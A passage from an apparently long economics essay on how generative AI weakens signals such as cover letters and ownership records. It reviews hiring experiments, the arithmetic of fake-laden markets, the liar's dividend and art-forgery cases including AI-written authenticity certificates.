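Using the tool seems to have raised a worker's chance of a callback by about 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7%, though the estimate is imprecise. The benefit of access to the tool tapered off after two months, as one would expect if early users gained from employers' trust until employers caught on.

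The Tilburg field experiments suggest that some parts of a cover letter stayed informative for longer than others. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues recruited 137 Dutch university students to write letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo. A random group could use ChatGPT. The firms' recruiters, who did not know about the two groups, rated the ChatGPT letters about 0.2 standard deviations higher, and the weaker applicants gained most. But the recruiters were no more interested in interviewing the applicants who had used ChatGPT.

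The reason appears to be that recruiters cared mainly about motivation and clarity. ChatGPT improved the introductions and conclusions but not the passages about why the student wanted the job. It cut grammatical mistakes by 39%, but it used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. The students had the free version from spring 2024, so a current model might not fail at the same passages.

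In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at telling which letters had involved AI. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues told them which ones had, the recruiters gave extra credit to the best letters written without it. As with images labelled human-made, applicants could get that credit by lying. Abbas Nejad and colleagues, also using a model, estimate that the resulting mismatch between workers and firms reduces efficiency by at most 0.8%. This estimate and Galdin and Silbert's simulation suggest that losing the written signal mostly changes who gets hired and causes only a small overall loss.

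### When AI improves screening

In all these cases AI helped weaker applicants at least as much as stronger ones. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that the opposite can happen. They write the quality of a letter or pitch as

quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

The evaluator wants to know the writer's expertise but sees only the pitch, which combines that expertise with a boost from AI. How well the pitch reveals expertise depends on who gets the larger boost. If novices gain about as much as experts, or somewhat more, the boost mostly makes expertise harder to judge. If experts gain far more, the gap between good and poor pitches widens, and the evaluator can identify experts more easily. In theory, screening also improves if AI helps novices so much more than experts that a plain pitch signals expertise, though this seems unlikely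 in practice.

The worked example can show the benign case. Suppose that before AI, a letter costs a good worker 45 and a weak worker 55. Neither writes one, because the gain is only 40. If AI cuts the costs to 15 and 50, good workers start writing letters and weak workers still don't, so a letter now signals a good worker. An expert who struggles to write in English might be one of these good workers.

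Cowgill and colleagues tested their model with 343 people who wrote pitches for jobs or start-up ideas, both in a field they knew and in one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Experienced recruiters and investors then judged how likely each writer was to be an expert. Overall, ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9%. But among writers from countries where English is not the main language, experts gained more from ChatGPT than novices did, and errors fell.

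The 4–9% figure is less solid than it looks, because it comes from measuring errors in proportional terms and from how unsure the evaluators were. The plain average of their squared errors rose by about 1%, which is indistinguishable from no change. The evaluators also knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, which employers normally don't know, and the experiment took place in 2023. The result for non-English-speaking countries is clear on one of the two accuracy measures and weak on the other. That result is decent evidence that AI can improve screening, but not a reason to expect an improvement in most hiring.

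### What employers use instead

When ChatGPT was available, evaluators in the same experiment offered 6–9% more for a costlier check, such as a background investigation. In a follow-up survey, recruiters most often said they would prefer interviews. Any replacement for the letter has to pass the same test, which is to cost weak applicants more than they stand to gain, and it will also shut out some good applicants.

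A long record of good reviews is hard for a weak worker to build, because weak work tends to get bad reviews. After the AI tool arrived on Freelancer.com, the link between callbacks and a worker's review score rose by 5%, according to Cui and colleagues. This hurts newcomers, who have no reviews. Galdin and Silbert's estimates from before AI imply that a beginner had to bid about $87 less than a highly rated rival to be equally attractive, other things equal. Newcomers could once close some of that gap with a good cover letter.

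Qian and Yu (2026) argue in *Screening AI-equipped applicants* that employers will be right to move this way. In their model, applicants differ in visible quality (credentials and work history), in hidden quality, and in how easily they can inflate the application materials meant to reveal hidden quality. The more applicants differ in that last ability, the more a strong application reflects it. In the limit, no hiring rule does better than ranking applicants by credentials and work history alone.

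Until that limit, the best simple rule has two tracks. The employer hires people with strong records without asking for a letter, and lets some of those who would otherwise miss out, such as newcomers, qualify through a demanding written task. Fewer places go to the second track as applicants' AI skills diverge, but it captures nearly all the value that written materials still have. The argument assumes that, among people with similar records, skill at using AI to apply is unrelated to skill at the job. That is plausible for surgeons, the example Qian and Yu give, but less so for an office job that involves using AI all day.

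There is also evidence that a good record itself now counts for less. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Siddiq and Zhang on freelance work that AI can readily assist with. The hiring advantage from stronger credentials and experience shrank by 6.2% after ChatGPT appeared, and by early 2026 it had shrunk by 10.3%. Clients may now see freelancers as interchangeable because AI does so much of the work. In the worked example, this would be like raising the weak worker's value from 60 to 95. A worker would then gain only 5 from being thought good, so a signal costing more than that would not be worth sending. Siddiq and Zhang cannot fully separate the effect of AI from changes in the kinds of job on offer.

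**Supervised tests.** A test keeps its value if candidates cannot use AI during it. Unsupervised tests have lost much of their value. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites an experiment at a British university in which examiners missed 94% of AI-written exam answers and gave them better marks than real students got. The accountancy body ACCA began moving its exams back to test centres in March 2026. The move excludes people who cannot easily travel to a centre.

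Banning AI can have similar effects without a test centre. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) recounts that after the programming site Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers, the answers became longer and showed more expertise, but fewer people took part.

AI interviews are a cheaper check, though video interviews have a separate problem with impostors. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 67,000 applicants to be interviewed by a person, by an AI or by whichever they chose, with human recruiters making every decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better early retention. But *Better Together* (2025) reports an experiment in which 75% of applicants dropped out when they had to complete an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes to apply. It also cites a trial by Hardy and colleagues in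 which an AI-scored interview cut the number who continued by about 53%, with the most qualified applicants and women most likely to leave.

These findings are compatible because everyone in Jabarian and Henkel's trial faced some kind of interview, whereas the other two studies added an interview to the application. The best applicants usually have other options, so an extra hurdle can deter them more than it deters weak applicants, which is the reverse of what a signal needs to do.

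An employee who refers a friend for a job risks some of their own reputation. AI can write the recommendation, but it cannot supply a colleague who will vouch for the candidate when the employer asks in person. Relying on referrals disadvantages people who know nobody at the firm, including many immigrants and many people whose parents did a different kind of work.

A flat application fee costs good and weak workers the same, so paying it isn't evidence of ability. It can be evidence of interest, because people stop applying for jobs they barely want. Freelancer.com already has a mild version of this. Free members get 6 bids a month, and members who pay $8.95 a month get 100.

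A deposit that workers lose if the job goes badly can also reveal ability. Suppose the deposit is 60, and good workers fail 5% of the time and weak ones 80%. Good workers then lose 3 on average, while weak ones lose 48, which is more than the 40 they would gain by being thought good. Better AI writing does not change those numbers. But good workers without 60 to spare cannot apply. An employer who keeps forfeited deposits also has a motive to find fault, so a neutral party has to hold the money.

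In the Tuck School of Business article, Galdin suggests a gentler version, in which the employer hires someone for the first 10% of a job and then decides about the rest. This may be the best replacement for coding tasks, since the employer sees actual work and the newcomer needs neither reviews nor savings. It works poorly for people with steady jobs, because few of them can resign for a trial.

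Cowgill and colleagues worry that employers who can afford none of these will use cruder clues, such as race or other demographic traits. This happened after some American laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms.

### When losing a signal is a gain

A signal can give employers accurate information and still be wasteful. In the worked example, before AI, good workers ended up with 90 and weak ones with 60, an average of 75. Once AI made letters nearly effortless to produce, everyone ended up with 79, so good workers lost 11 and weak workers gained 19. Employers broke even in both cases. The average rose by 4 because people stopped putting so much effort into letters. If employers stopped expecting letters, everyone would have 80.

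This result depends on every applicant getting a job, so that the signal affects pay but not output. Suppose instead that there are jobs for only half the applicants and the rest produce nothing. With a working signal, employers hire only good workers, and each job yields 90, which is the worker's output of 100 minus the 10 spent on one letter. Without it, the average hire produces 80 and the two applicants for each job spend 1 each on letters, so each job yields 78.

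Freelancer.com is closer to the second case. It had about 29 applicants per job before ChatGPT, and proposals took only a minute and a half to write, so the burden was small. That helps explain why Galdin and Silbert's simulation shows a net loss even though it counts the saved writing time as a benefit. The case for abolishing a signal is stronger when the signal takes weeks of work and barely affects who is chosen.

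Qian and Yu also argue that an employer who cares only about the quality of hires has no reason to drop a writing task that is no longer useful, because the burden falls on applicants. In their model, that burden can be nearly as large as the benefit of getting the job. Removing the task would then help applicants greatly without changing who is hired.

It also matters whether the effort produces anything besides the signal. Cetemen and Ozdenoren model early-career work that both shows ability and builds skill. Before AI, workers put in more effort than they would if employers could see their ability directly, a situation Cetemen and Ozdenoren call a rat race. AI lets weaker workers buy some of their output, so abler workers have to submit more to stay ahead. Unless AI is very cheap, those at the top work even harder than before.

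Whether workers benefit from AI depends on whether the submitted work is useful in itself. A student's essay is useful only for grading, so as long as essays still distinguish stronger students from weaker ones, no student gains from being able to buy one, and any overall gain goes to the AI companies. If the work has another use, as software does, sufficiently cheap AI leaves workers better off in total because AI produces much more of it.

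As AI gets cheaper, the effort students put into essays falls towards zero, and so does the skill they build by writing them. Cover letters are different, because few people become better programmers by writing them.

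## Calculating how much doubt takes off a price

Buyers who can't tell genuine goods from fakes offer roughly the average value of the goods on sale, so honest sellers receive less than their goods are worth. Employers who can't tell good workers from weak ones similarly pay everyone an average wage.

Suppose a genuine picture is worth 100,000 and a fake 1,000. If 5% of the pictures on offer are fakes, the average picture is worth

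0.95 × 100,000 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 95,050

and that is the most a buyer will pay. Each further percentage point of fakes takes off another 990. This arithmetic is for deceptive counterfeits, which fool their buyers and which Grossman and Shapiro, in *Counterfeit-Product Trade*, were early to model. Someone who knowingly buys a copy just pays the 1,000.

Now suppose that owners of genuine pictures won't sell for less than 80,000. The price drops to that level when about 20% of pictures are fakes. Beyond that, the owners withdraw, only fakes remain, and the price is 1,000. Going from 19% fakes to 21% therefore takes the price from about 81,200 to 1,000. In practice, owners have different minimum prices, so the market would shrink in stages, as Akerlof's does. If owners were keener to sell and would accept 60,000, the market would last until about 40% of pictures were fakes.

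De Cooman's *The Economic Consequences of Generative AI on the Art Market* applies this reasoning to AI-made art sold as human-made. To show how much an attribution can matter, he cites *Salvator Mundi*, which sold for about $60 in the 1950s as a copy by one of Leonardo's students and for $450.3 million in 2017 as a Leonardo, though experts have since expressed doubts about the attribution. At the 2017 price, each extra percentage point of doubt lowers the painting's value by about $4.5 million.

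Buyers seldom know the true share of fakes, so they pay according to their estimate. If 5% of pictures are fakes but buyers think 15% are, they pay 85,150, and each honest seller loses 9,900 because of fakes that don't exist. A scare about AI forgery can therefore lower prices before any forger has entered the market. Cautious buyers will offer less than the average value, because someone who buys a single picture has no other purchases to make up for a fake.

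### What a test is worth

Suppose a laboratory can identify fakes with certainty for 3,000. An owner who has a genuine picture tested can sell it for 100,000 and keep 97,000 after paying the fee. That is more than the picture would sell for untested once more than about 3% of the pictures on the market are fakes.

With the test, the honest owner keeps 97,000 however many fakes there are, so the market no longer fails at 20%. If the test is perfect, an honest seller never loses more to doubt than the cost of verification.

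The fee can become hard to avoid, though. When most owners of genuine pictures have them tested, buyers start to treat an untested picture as a probable fake. Even if only 1% of all pictures are fakes, an owner may then have to pay 3,000 to remove a doubt that took only 990 off the price before testing became common.

Most tests are imperfect. Suppose an auction house, at its own expense, runs a test that passes every genuine picture and catches 90% of fakes on a pool with 30% fakes. Out of 100 pictures, 70 genuine ones and 3 fakes pass. About 4% of the pictures that pass are fake, so the price is about 95,900. The table shows the results of the same test on other pools.

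| Fakes in the pool | Average value untested | Fakes among pictures that pass | Average value after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95,050 | 0.5% | 99,500 |
| 15% | 85,150 | 1.7% | 98,300 |
| 30% | 70,300 | 4.1% | 95,900 |
| 90% | 10,900 | 47% | 53,100 |

When 30% of submitted pictures are fake, the test keeps a market going that would otherwise have failed. At 90% it no longer can, because owners of genuine pictures won't sell for 53,100. The test still catches the same share of fakes, but forgers have submitted so many that the ones it misses are nearly as numerous as the genuine works. So buyers who are told that a test catches 90% of fakes also need to know what share of the submitted pictures are fake.

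Tests also reject some genuine works. If this one wrongly rejected 5% of them, the price of pictures that pass would barely change in the 30% pool. But one honest owner in twenty would have a picture worth only about 12,400 to anyone who knew the result.

### What it takes to deter a forger

Forgers decide how many fakes to put into the pool. In the 30% case, a fake has a one-in-ten chance of passing and then sells for about 95,900, so each attempt is worth about 9,600 on average. If forging is free and failure costs nothing, forgers will keep adding fakes until the pool looks like the bottom row of the table.

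A penalty on each fake that the test catches can stop this. To make forging unprofitable, it has to be at least

(chance of passing × price − cost of forging) ÷ chance of failing

If forging is free, the penalty needed is 9,600 ÷ 0.9, or roughly 10,700. If a convincing fake cost 5,000 to make, a penalty of about 5,100 would be enough, and if it cost 9,600 or more, no penalty would be needed. Much of the deterrence used to come from the forger's own costs, so penalties have to increase as those costs fall towards zero. If deterrence succeeds and buyers stop worrying, the price returns to 100,000, and the penalty needed to keep forgers out rises to about 11,100.

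High fabrication costs also used to protect small transactions. If a fake costs 5,000 to make and passes one time in ten, forging loses money on average for anything that sells for less than 50,000. When forging is free, it can be profitable at any price, which helps explain why people now fake receipts for about $100.

A penalty deters only if somebody can collect it. If the authorities can trace just one forger in five, the penalty has to be five times as large, about 53,000. A seller abroad with an invented identity may face no penalty. The auction house can avoid this problem by taking money before it runs the test. If every seller pays a 3,000 test fee, a forger's expected gain falls to about 6,600, and a further penalty of 7,300 is enough. A forfeitable deposit, like the one for job applicants, would impose that penalty without anyone having to find the forger.

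A buyer with a guarantor no longer needs to trace the forger or even identify the seller. Both are harder now that AI can fake a person as well as a picture.

Banknotes became much cheaper to fake in the 1990s, when scanners and colour printers became good enough to copy them. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) uses data mostly from the US Secret Service, which handles counterfeit money. Among the fake $20 notes that reached the public, the share made digitally rose from 14% in 1995 to over 98% in 2004. The share of fake money that police seized before it circulated fell from about 90% to about 20% by the 2000s.

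Only about one US note in 10,000 was fake. In Quercioli and Smith's model, forgers enter until their profits, after expected legal penalties, fall to zero. Anyone caught holding a fake loses its full value, so people check more carefully when fakes are common or the note is high-value. Making notes easier to check can help a great deal. When Canada introduced multicoloured notes in the 1970s, the rate of fakes found in circulation temporarily fell by 93–99%.

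This is encouraging, but banknotes have protections that most documents lack. A single issuer can redesign them, millions of people check them daily, and the Secret Service estimates that nearly 99% of its counterfeiting arrests end in conviction. An AI-made invoice from an unknown sender has none of these protections.

### Who bears the loss

If one note in 10,000 is fake, the expected loss on a $20 note is a fifth of a cent, so no shop discounts it. Counterfeiting still cost the American public $80 million in 2011, and the government bears the cost of redesigning the currency every seven to ten years.

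In the picture market with 30% fakes and the 90% test, undetected fakes cost about 4,100 per picture sold. Who bears that cost depends on how the sale is arranged.

| Who takes the loss on a fake | How the cost shows up |
|---|---|
| Buyer | A discount on every picture |
| Seller | Delayed payment while someone checks, or a higher price |
| Platform | A higher fee on every sale |
| Insurer or other guarantor | A premium, and slower payment of claims |
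| State | Taxes that pay for policing, inspection and new banknotes |

If none of them will take the loss on terms the others accept, there is no trade. Price data won't show this, because they include only completed sales.

Honest people often end up paying for other people's losses from forgery. A buyer stuck with a fake loses nearly everything, but buyers as a group have already taken 4,100 off the price of each picture, so honest sellers bear the loss. A fee or premium likewise falls on honest customers. Lenders that lose money on forged loan files can pass the loss on to honest borrowers through higher interest rates.

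The loss should fall on whoever can reduce it most cheaply. A guarantor that refunds buyers of fakes must charge at least 4,100 a picture. A test that catches 95% of fakes instead of 90% would halve that cost, so the guarantor would pay up to about 2,000 a picture for it. An individual buyer has no laboratory and can only offer a lower price. A guarantor can also spread its losses over thousands of sales, but if forgers learn to beat the test, many of its guarantees will fail at once and it may not have enough money to cover them.

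The choice can be awkward with online refunds. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes reports of customers who allegedly used AI to make goods look rotten or damaged in photographs, then claimed refunds without returning anything. Platforms and service centres said they couldn't tell whether AI had made the images. If the platform accepts every photograph, it or the seller pays for the fraud. If it requires customers to return the goods, honest customers wait longer, and some may not bother to send back a box of rotten fruit.

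### Does doubt help a trusted source?

A seller with a good test can gain from other people's fakes. In the first table, when fakes rise from 5% to 15% of the pool, an untested picture loses 9,900 in value, while a tested one loses only 1,200. The premium for a tested picture therefore triples, from about 4,400 to 13,100.

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) propose the same mechanism for news in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, and test it with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took a short quiz. A random half tried to spot the AI-generated images in pairs of photographs. The others had to name the countries where the pictures were taken. The first group got 28% of answers right, barely better than guessing among four options, while the second got 88%.

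The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation and slightly less trusting of every news source they rated, including the *Süddeutsche*. Trust fell by 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 paper and by 0.05 in an updated account by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026). Yet over the next three days, these readers visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more than the other group. That difference then faded, but after five months about 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the other group.

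That is a large effect for a four-minute quiz, and Campante and colleagues estimate that it would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. But it amounts to roughly 40 subscriptions among the about 6,000 people they could track. No one knows why the effect lasted, since a survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no lasting effect on worry or trust.

The experiment is decent evidence that doubt makes existing customers of a trusted source more loyal. It doesn't show that they would pay more, because the amount readers said they would pay did not change. It also gives little reason to expect new customers, because the extra visits came from people who already read the paper often, while light readers visited no more than before.

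### The liar's dividend

Doubt also helps people discredit true evidence. Once everyone knows that AI can fake a video, someone caught on a real one can call it fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this gain the *liar's dividend*.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which a former politician said something offensive. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as false, claiming either that nobody knows what to believe any more or that opponents were behind it.

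Both excuses helped the politician when participants had only read about the incident. In the first experiment, the share who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. When participants had seen the video, the excuses didn't help in three of four tests. The exception was the excuse that blamed opponents, tested in November 2022, just after the US midterm elections. In another test, a fact-check rejecting the excuse eliminated the benefit.

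AI may have little to do with this. Schiff and colleagues found that calling the story misinformation won more support than apologising, but they couldn't distinguish its effect from that of a plain denial, which liars could use long before AI.

The video result may also be out of date. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, supposedly drunk. They then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, politicians who made the false deepfake claim scored about 4.2 and those who apologised about 3.0.

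Much of that gap probably arose because apologising meant admitting to being drunk at work. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Grohmann and colleagues found that greater suspicion of the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference. But participants who read the lie rated the real video as more likely to be manipulated, so video offers less protection than the American experiments suggest. The experiment took place in early 2024, and fake video has become far more convincing since.

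People can also become suspicious when no one is lying to them. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 100 people in which watching AI videos made participants doubt the genuine videos they saw afterwards, even though the AI videos were clearly labelled.

A claim of fakery still has to be plausible. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of online reactions in Sudan, quotes a reply to the politician Mubarak Ardol, who had posted that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice. The commenter said that someone might bother to fake an influential person, but that Ardol was nobody.

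In a legal or commercial dispute, a claim of fabrication may help the party making it without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which is about the International Criminal Court, argues that such a claim can be useful to a defendant even if the judges reject it. One reason, according to *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), is that the other side may then have to prove that its evidence is authentic.

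Suppose a customer agreed by telephone to pay a supplier 2,000 and now says the recording of the call is fake. If an expert examination costs 3,000, the supplier may do better to write off the debt, even if both know the recording is genuine. A guarantor has the same problem with a buyer who regrets a purchase and calls a genuine picture fake to get a refund. A penalty can help, as it can with forgers. If the customer has to pay for the examination when the recording proves genuine, the lie costs the customer 3,000 instead of saving 2,000.

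## Authenticating art, collectibles and luxury goods

Art buyers combine expert judgement of the style, laboratory tests of the materials and the ownership record, because nobody sells a test that identifies every fake picture with certainty. Of the three, AI has mostly made the ownership record cheaper to fake, since that record is largely paperwork.

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it cannot settle | What AI can fake cheaply |
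|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement of style | That a picture is too clumsy or uncharacteristic to be the artist's | Whether a very good picture is the artist's | Letters and certificates from experts, real or invented |
| Tests of materials | That a picture contains something newer than its supposed date | Who painted it | A laboratory's report, but not the paint |
| Ownership record | That a certain picture came from the artist | Whether the picture on sale is that one | Invoices, letters and old photographs |

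### Judging style and testing paint

In *Why Do Forgeries Sometimes Deceive Experts?*, Kallir (2021) writes that she sees about one fake a week and that most wouldn't fool even a moderately experienced dealer. She compiled the *catalogue raisonné*, the scholarly list of an artist's known works, for both Egon Schiele and Grandma Moses.

Experts call the skill of judging authenticity connoisseurship, and it draws on records and close comparison as well as instinct. According to *Is Canada's art scene ready for AI?* (Karamali, 2026), the firm Art Experts Canada keeps a database of where the painter Norval Morrisseau was living and which colours he used at different times. Its staff compare the brushstrokes, textures and lines in suspect pictures with those in hundreds of real ones.

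A good fake is much harder to judge. Sotheby's once sold a *Saint Jerome* linked to the Renaissance painter Parmigianino. *How to spot a perfect fake* (2020) reports that David Ekserdjian, one of the few art historians who doubted the painting, said he hadn't felt the "prickle of recognition" he expected, but that it hadn't looked like a forgery to him either. Even the cracks in the paint matched the usual pattern in Italian paintings of the period.

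In 2016 Sotheby's sent the *Saint Jerome* and a portrait attributed to Frans Hals to Orion Analytical, a conservation laboratory in Massachusetts. Orion found modern pigments in both, and Sotheby's refunded the buyers. A single modern pigment rules out a sixteenth-century date unless a restorer added it.

Finding only old pigments in a painting does much less to prove who made it, because a pupil or rival of the artist would have used the same ones. Tests of materials are also weaker for recent art, since a forger can buy the paint that a living artist uses. Buyers of recent art therefore depend more on paperwork, which is the kind of evidence AI fakes best.

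Sotheby's paid the refunds under a guarantee that lasts five years after a sale. The guarantee covers "a modern forgery intended to deceive", so a buyer whose Parmigianino turns out to be by an honest sixteenth-century follower can't claim a refund.

Experts may also keep their doubts to themselves. In 1995 a collector sued the Pollock-Krasner Foundation because he thought his picture belonged in Jackson Pollock's catalogue raisonné. David Anfam, who compiled Mark Rothko's catalogue raisonné, warned in The Art Newspaper's *Scholarly debate will be stifled after Knoedler* that fear of lawsuits would silence scholars. An expert who rejects a valuable picture risks a legal bill and usually gains nothing, so the absence of public doubts is weak evidence that a work is authentic.

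### Forged histories before AI

Forgers have long known that a convincing ownership history can make up for weaknesses in a picture. Starting in 1986, John Myatt painted about 200 fakes in the styles of nine modern masters. His partner John Drewe placed them through Sotheby's, Christie's and other auction houses, according to Center for Art Law's *When Imitation Is Not Flattery*. Drewe supplied false ownership records and tampered with documents in the Tate's archives, so a researcher checking a picture's history there could have found false evidence that it was genuine.

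Wolfgang Beltracchi and three collaborators pleaded guilty in October 2011 to faking works in the styles of Derain, Léger, Max Ernst and others. PBS's *Economic Inequality and Fakery* notes that they had deceived leading experts. Beltracchi's wife had claimed that pictures came from her grandfather's art collection, which never existed. A laboratory helped expose the fraud when it found titanium white in a picture dated 1914, before artists could buy that pigment.

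Knoedler, a New York gallery that had been in business for 165 years, had little more than a dealer's story as the ownership record for works attributed to Rothko, Pollock and others. The dealer, Glafira Rosales, said that an anonymous collector had bought them through an intermediary and stored them for decades. This secrecy also gave buyers a reason not to expect much paperwork. The Art Newspaper (2013) reported from court papers that a painter in Queens had allegedly made all the works and that more than $80 million had changed hands.

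One of the fake Rothkos shows how a false ownership history can become more credible as a painting is resold. Knoedler paid Rosales $170,000 for it and sold it to another gallery for $320,000 in 1998. *Christie's sold fake Knoedler Rothko 'worth' $4m* (Gilbert, 2013) reports that by May 2009 the painting was in a Christie's auction with an estimate of $3–4 million, and that the catalogue listed the invented Mexican collector as a previous owner. Later researchers could then cite Christie's as a source for the false history.

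Museums can lend the same kind of authority. In 2022 the FBI seized more than two dozen paintings attributed to Jean-Michel Basquiat from the Orlando Museum of Art. The owners then claimed $19.7 million from two insurers, which asked a court to block the claim (Schneider, 2025, *Insurers deny $19.7 million claim for fake Basquiat paintings*). The owners argued that the insurers should have checked whether the paintings were genuine. The dispute shows why buyers should ask whether a policy covers authenticity as well as theft and damage before relying on an insurer as a guarantor.

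### Certificates written by AI

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers and brokers were seeing AI-written invoices, valuations, ownership records and certificates of authenticity. According to Fakti's *Fraudsters are using AI to generate art authenticity documents* (2025), one insurance adjuster received dozens of certificates with a claim for a collection of decorative paintings. The certificates looked convincing until the adjuster noticed that every picture had the same description.

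Wilkins's *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art* gives a different account of the same case, in which the giveaway was the file's metadata, hidden information about how and when it was made. In both accounts the adjuster caught a careless mistake, and more careful fakes may have got through. Nobody quoted in these reports gave a count, so the reports show that the practice exists but not that it is common.

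Fakers used to steal or copy the letterhead of a respected institution. With AI, says Harry Smith of the valuation firm Gurr Johns in ArtDependence's *Frauders use AI to make Fake Art seem Real* (2025), "You don't have to invent a professorial expert anymore". Grace Best-Devereux, an adjuster at the claims firm Sedgwick, fears she may soon be unable to spot a suspicious document by reading it.

Some of the false records came from honest owners who had asked a chatbot to find their picture's history and believed the references it invented. Penalties won't deter people who think their papers are genuine. Asking every seller to name the archive that holds each original document would expose many of these mistakes, because the owner would have to look for the documents.

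### Two forgers undone by their stationery

In October 2022, Andrew Crowley offered Sotheby's three stone figures, supposedly from the Bronze Age Cyclades and inherited from his grandfather. His invoices were dated 1976. Sotheby's specialists noticed inconsistencies, and its lawyers called the police. Officers tracked down the designer of the typeface on the invoices and learned that nobody had used it before 2001, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Fraudster sentenced after investigation by Met's Art and Antiques Unit*. Crowley pleaded guilty to fraud in February 2026 and received a two-year suspended sentence that May.

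Crowley's attempt to sell figures through Sotheby's is a useful guide to which checks will last, although police don't mention AI and he approached the auction house a month before ChatGPT came out. The invoices named a John Crowley at a London address in 1976, but *Man jailed as Sotheby's due diligence foils antiquities fraud* (Pryor, 2026) reports that nobody of that name was registered there that year. That check works however good the invoice looks. The headline is wrong about jail, but Pryor adds that the judge seems to have accepted that Crowley believed the figures were ancient, so forged papers can come from a seller who sincerely believes the object is genuine.

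In an earlier case, Aleksander Ribnikov wanted £80,000–100,000 for a supposedly Greek bowl that he said he had bought in 1987. But his record of the purchase was in a Poundland notebook made after 2013 (Art Law & More, *Fraudster forged provenance documents in a Poundland notebook*, 2017).

Paper, ink and type exposed both men. A scan or emailed file lacks many of these clues, so it makes sense for a buyer to ask for the original. If the price is high enough to justify the work, a researcher can also look for a matching record that the seller has never controlled. Drewe's tampering shows that even a museum archive can be compromised, but a forger who writes a fake letter with AI still has to get it into the Tate's archive.

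### Can software recognise an artist's hand?

AI may also help authenticators by comparing a disputed work with images of accepted ones. The de Brécy Tondo, a round painting of the Madonna and Child, shows how much the result depends on what the software measures. In 2023, researchers at the universities of Bradford and Nottingham used facial recognition and found the Madonna's face 97% similar to the one in Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*, which they took as strong evidence that Raphael had painted both. Art Recognition, a Swiss company that uses AI to analyse paintings, then put the probability that Raphael had not painted the tondo at 85%.

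The two figures measure different things. The 97% figure is how similar two faces are, and a good copy of Raphael's Madonna would also match closely, so it isn't the probability that one person painted both. Art Recognition did address who painted the work, but its 85% probability is useful only if about 85% of the company's past answers at that level were right.

Disputed pictures can't show how accurate the software is, because nobody knows for certain who painted them. Karamali reports that Art Recognition has also analysed one such picture, *The Polish Rider*, which some scholars have doubted is by Rembrandt. A proper trial would use pictures of known authorship that the software had never seen, including forgeries good enough to have fooled experts.

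"AI is only as good as what you put into it," the art historian Anna Hudson told Karamali. Software learns an artist's style from works that experts have already accepted as authentic. If some of those attributions are wrong, it learns the errors, so its agreement with an expert is weaker evidence than a second independent opinion. Heavy restoration can also cause mistakes by covering the artist's brushwork with someone else's.

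Even an accurate program would miss many fakes where fakes are common. Jonathan Sommer, who runs Art Experts Canada and has a commercial interest in the subject, estimates that 4,000 to 6,000 fake Morrisseaus are still in circulation. A program that missed one in ten would pass 400 to 600 of them. It could still offer a cheap way to choose which pictures to test in a laboratory.

Finding a fake doesn't remove it from the market, because its owner can still sell it. Art Experts Canada offers customers a large refund on its fees if they hand over a picture that turns out to be fake. The firm has taken more than 50 fake Morrisseaus out of circulation this way in 2026.

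### What happens to prices when a forgery comes to light

Bocart and Oosterlinck (2011), in *Discoveries of fakes*, studied how the discovery of a fake affects sales of the forged artist's other works. Prices fell, but only after a delay, perhaps because owners put off selling. Close to a year after the news, prices rose again, which Bocart and Oosterlinck take as a sign that buyers thought the fakes were gone. The chance that a work would sell hardly changed.

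Sellers did change where they sold. Before a discovery, they were less likely to sell the artist's works through Sotheby's or Christie's, possibly because some wanted to avoid close scrutiny. Afterwards they used these houses more, as one would expect if buyers cared more about who had checked a picture.

The discovery of fakes can affect the prices of cheap and expensive works differently. Scorcu, Vici and Zanola (2021), in *To fake or not to fake*, studied 453 sales of Alberto Giacometti's sculptures between 2000 and 2015. In August 2009, German police uncovered about 1,000 fakes, at least twice the number of sculptures Giacometti is thought to have made. Prices then fell for cheaper and mid-priced works but rose at the top of the market, around the 90th percentile. The effects faded within a few years.

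Wealthy buyers seem to have moved to famous pieces whose history nobody doubted. The evidence is thin, though, with about 28 sales a year, and the scandal broke during a financial crisis. Scorcu and colleagues compared Giacometti's prices with an index of all sculpture to allow for the crisis, but his mid-priced works were already moving differently from the index before the scandal.

*In Art We Trust* (Li, Ma and Renneboog, 2021) identified 54 frauds between 2007 and 2016 and compared other works by the forged artists with works by unaffected artists. After a fraud was discovered, works whose auction catalogue gave no history sold for 23.4% less, while those with a documented history sold for 55% more.

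I would not expect a scandal alone to raise prices by 55%.

The price of documented works doubled relative to that of undocumented ones. This relative change is more informative than either group's price change alone, because forgers tend to pick artists whose prices are already climbing, and the comparison adjusts for an artist's usual price level but not for growing popularity. Growing popularity should raise the prices of documented and undocumented works alike.

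Bocart and Oosterlinck may have found such a mild effect because undocumented works lost value while documented ones gained, leaving the average almost unchanged.

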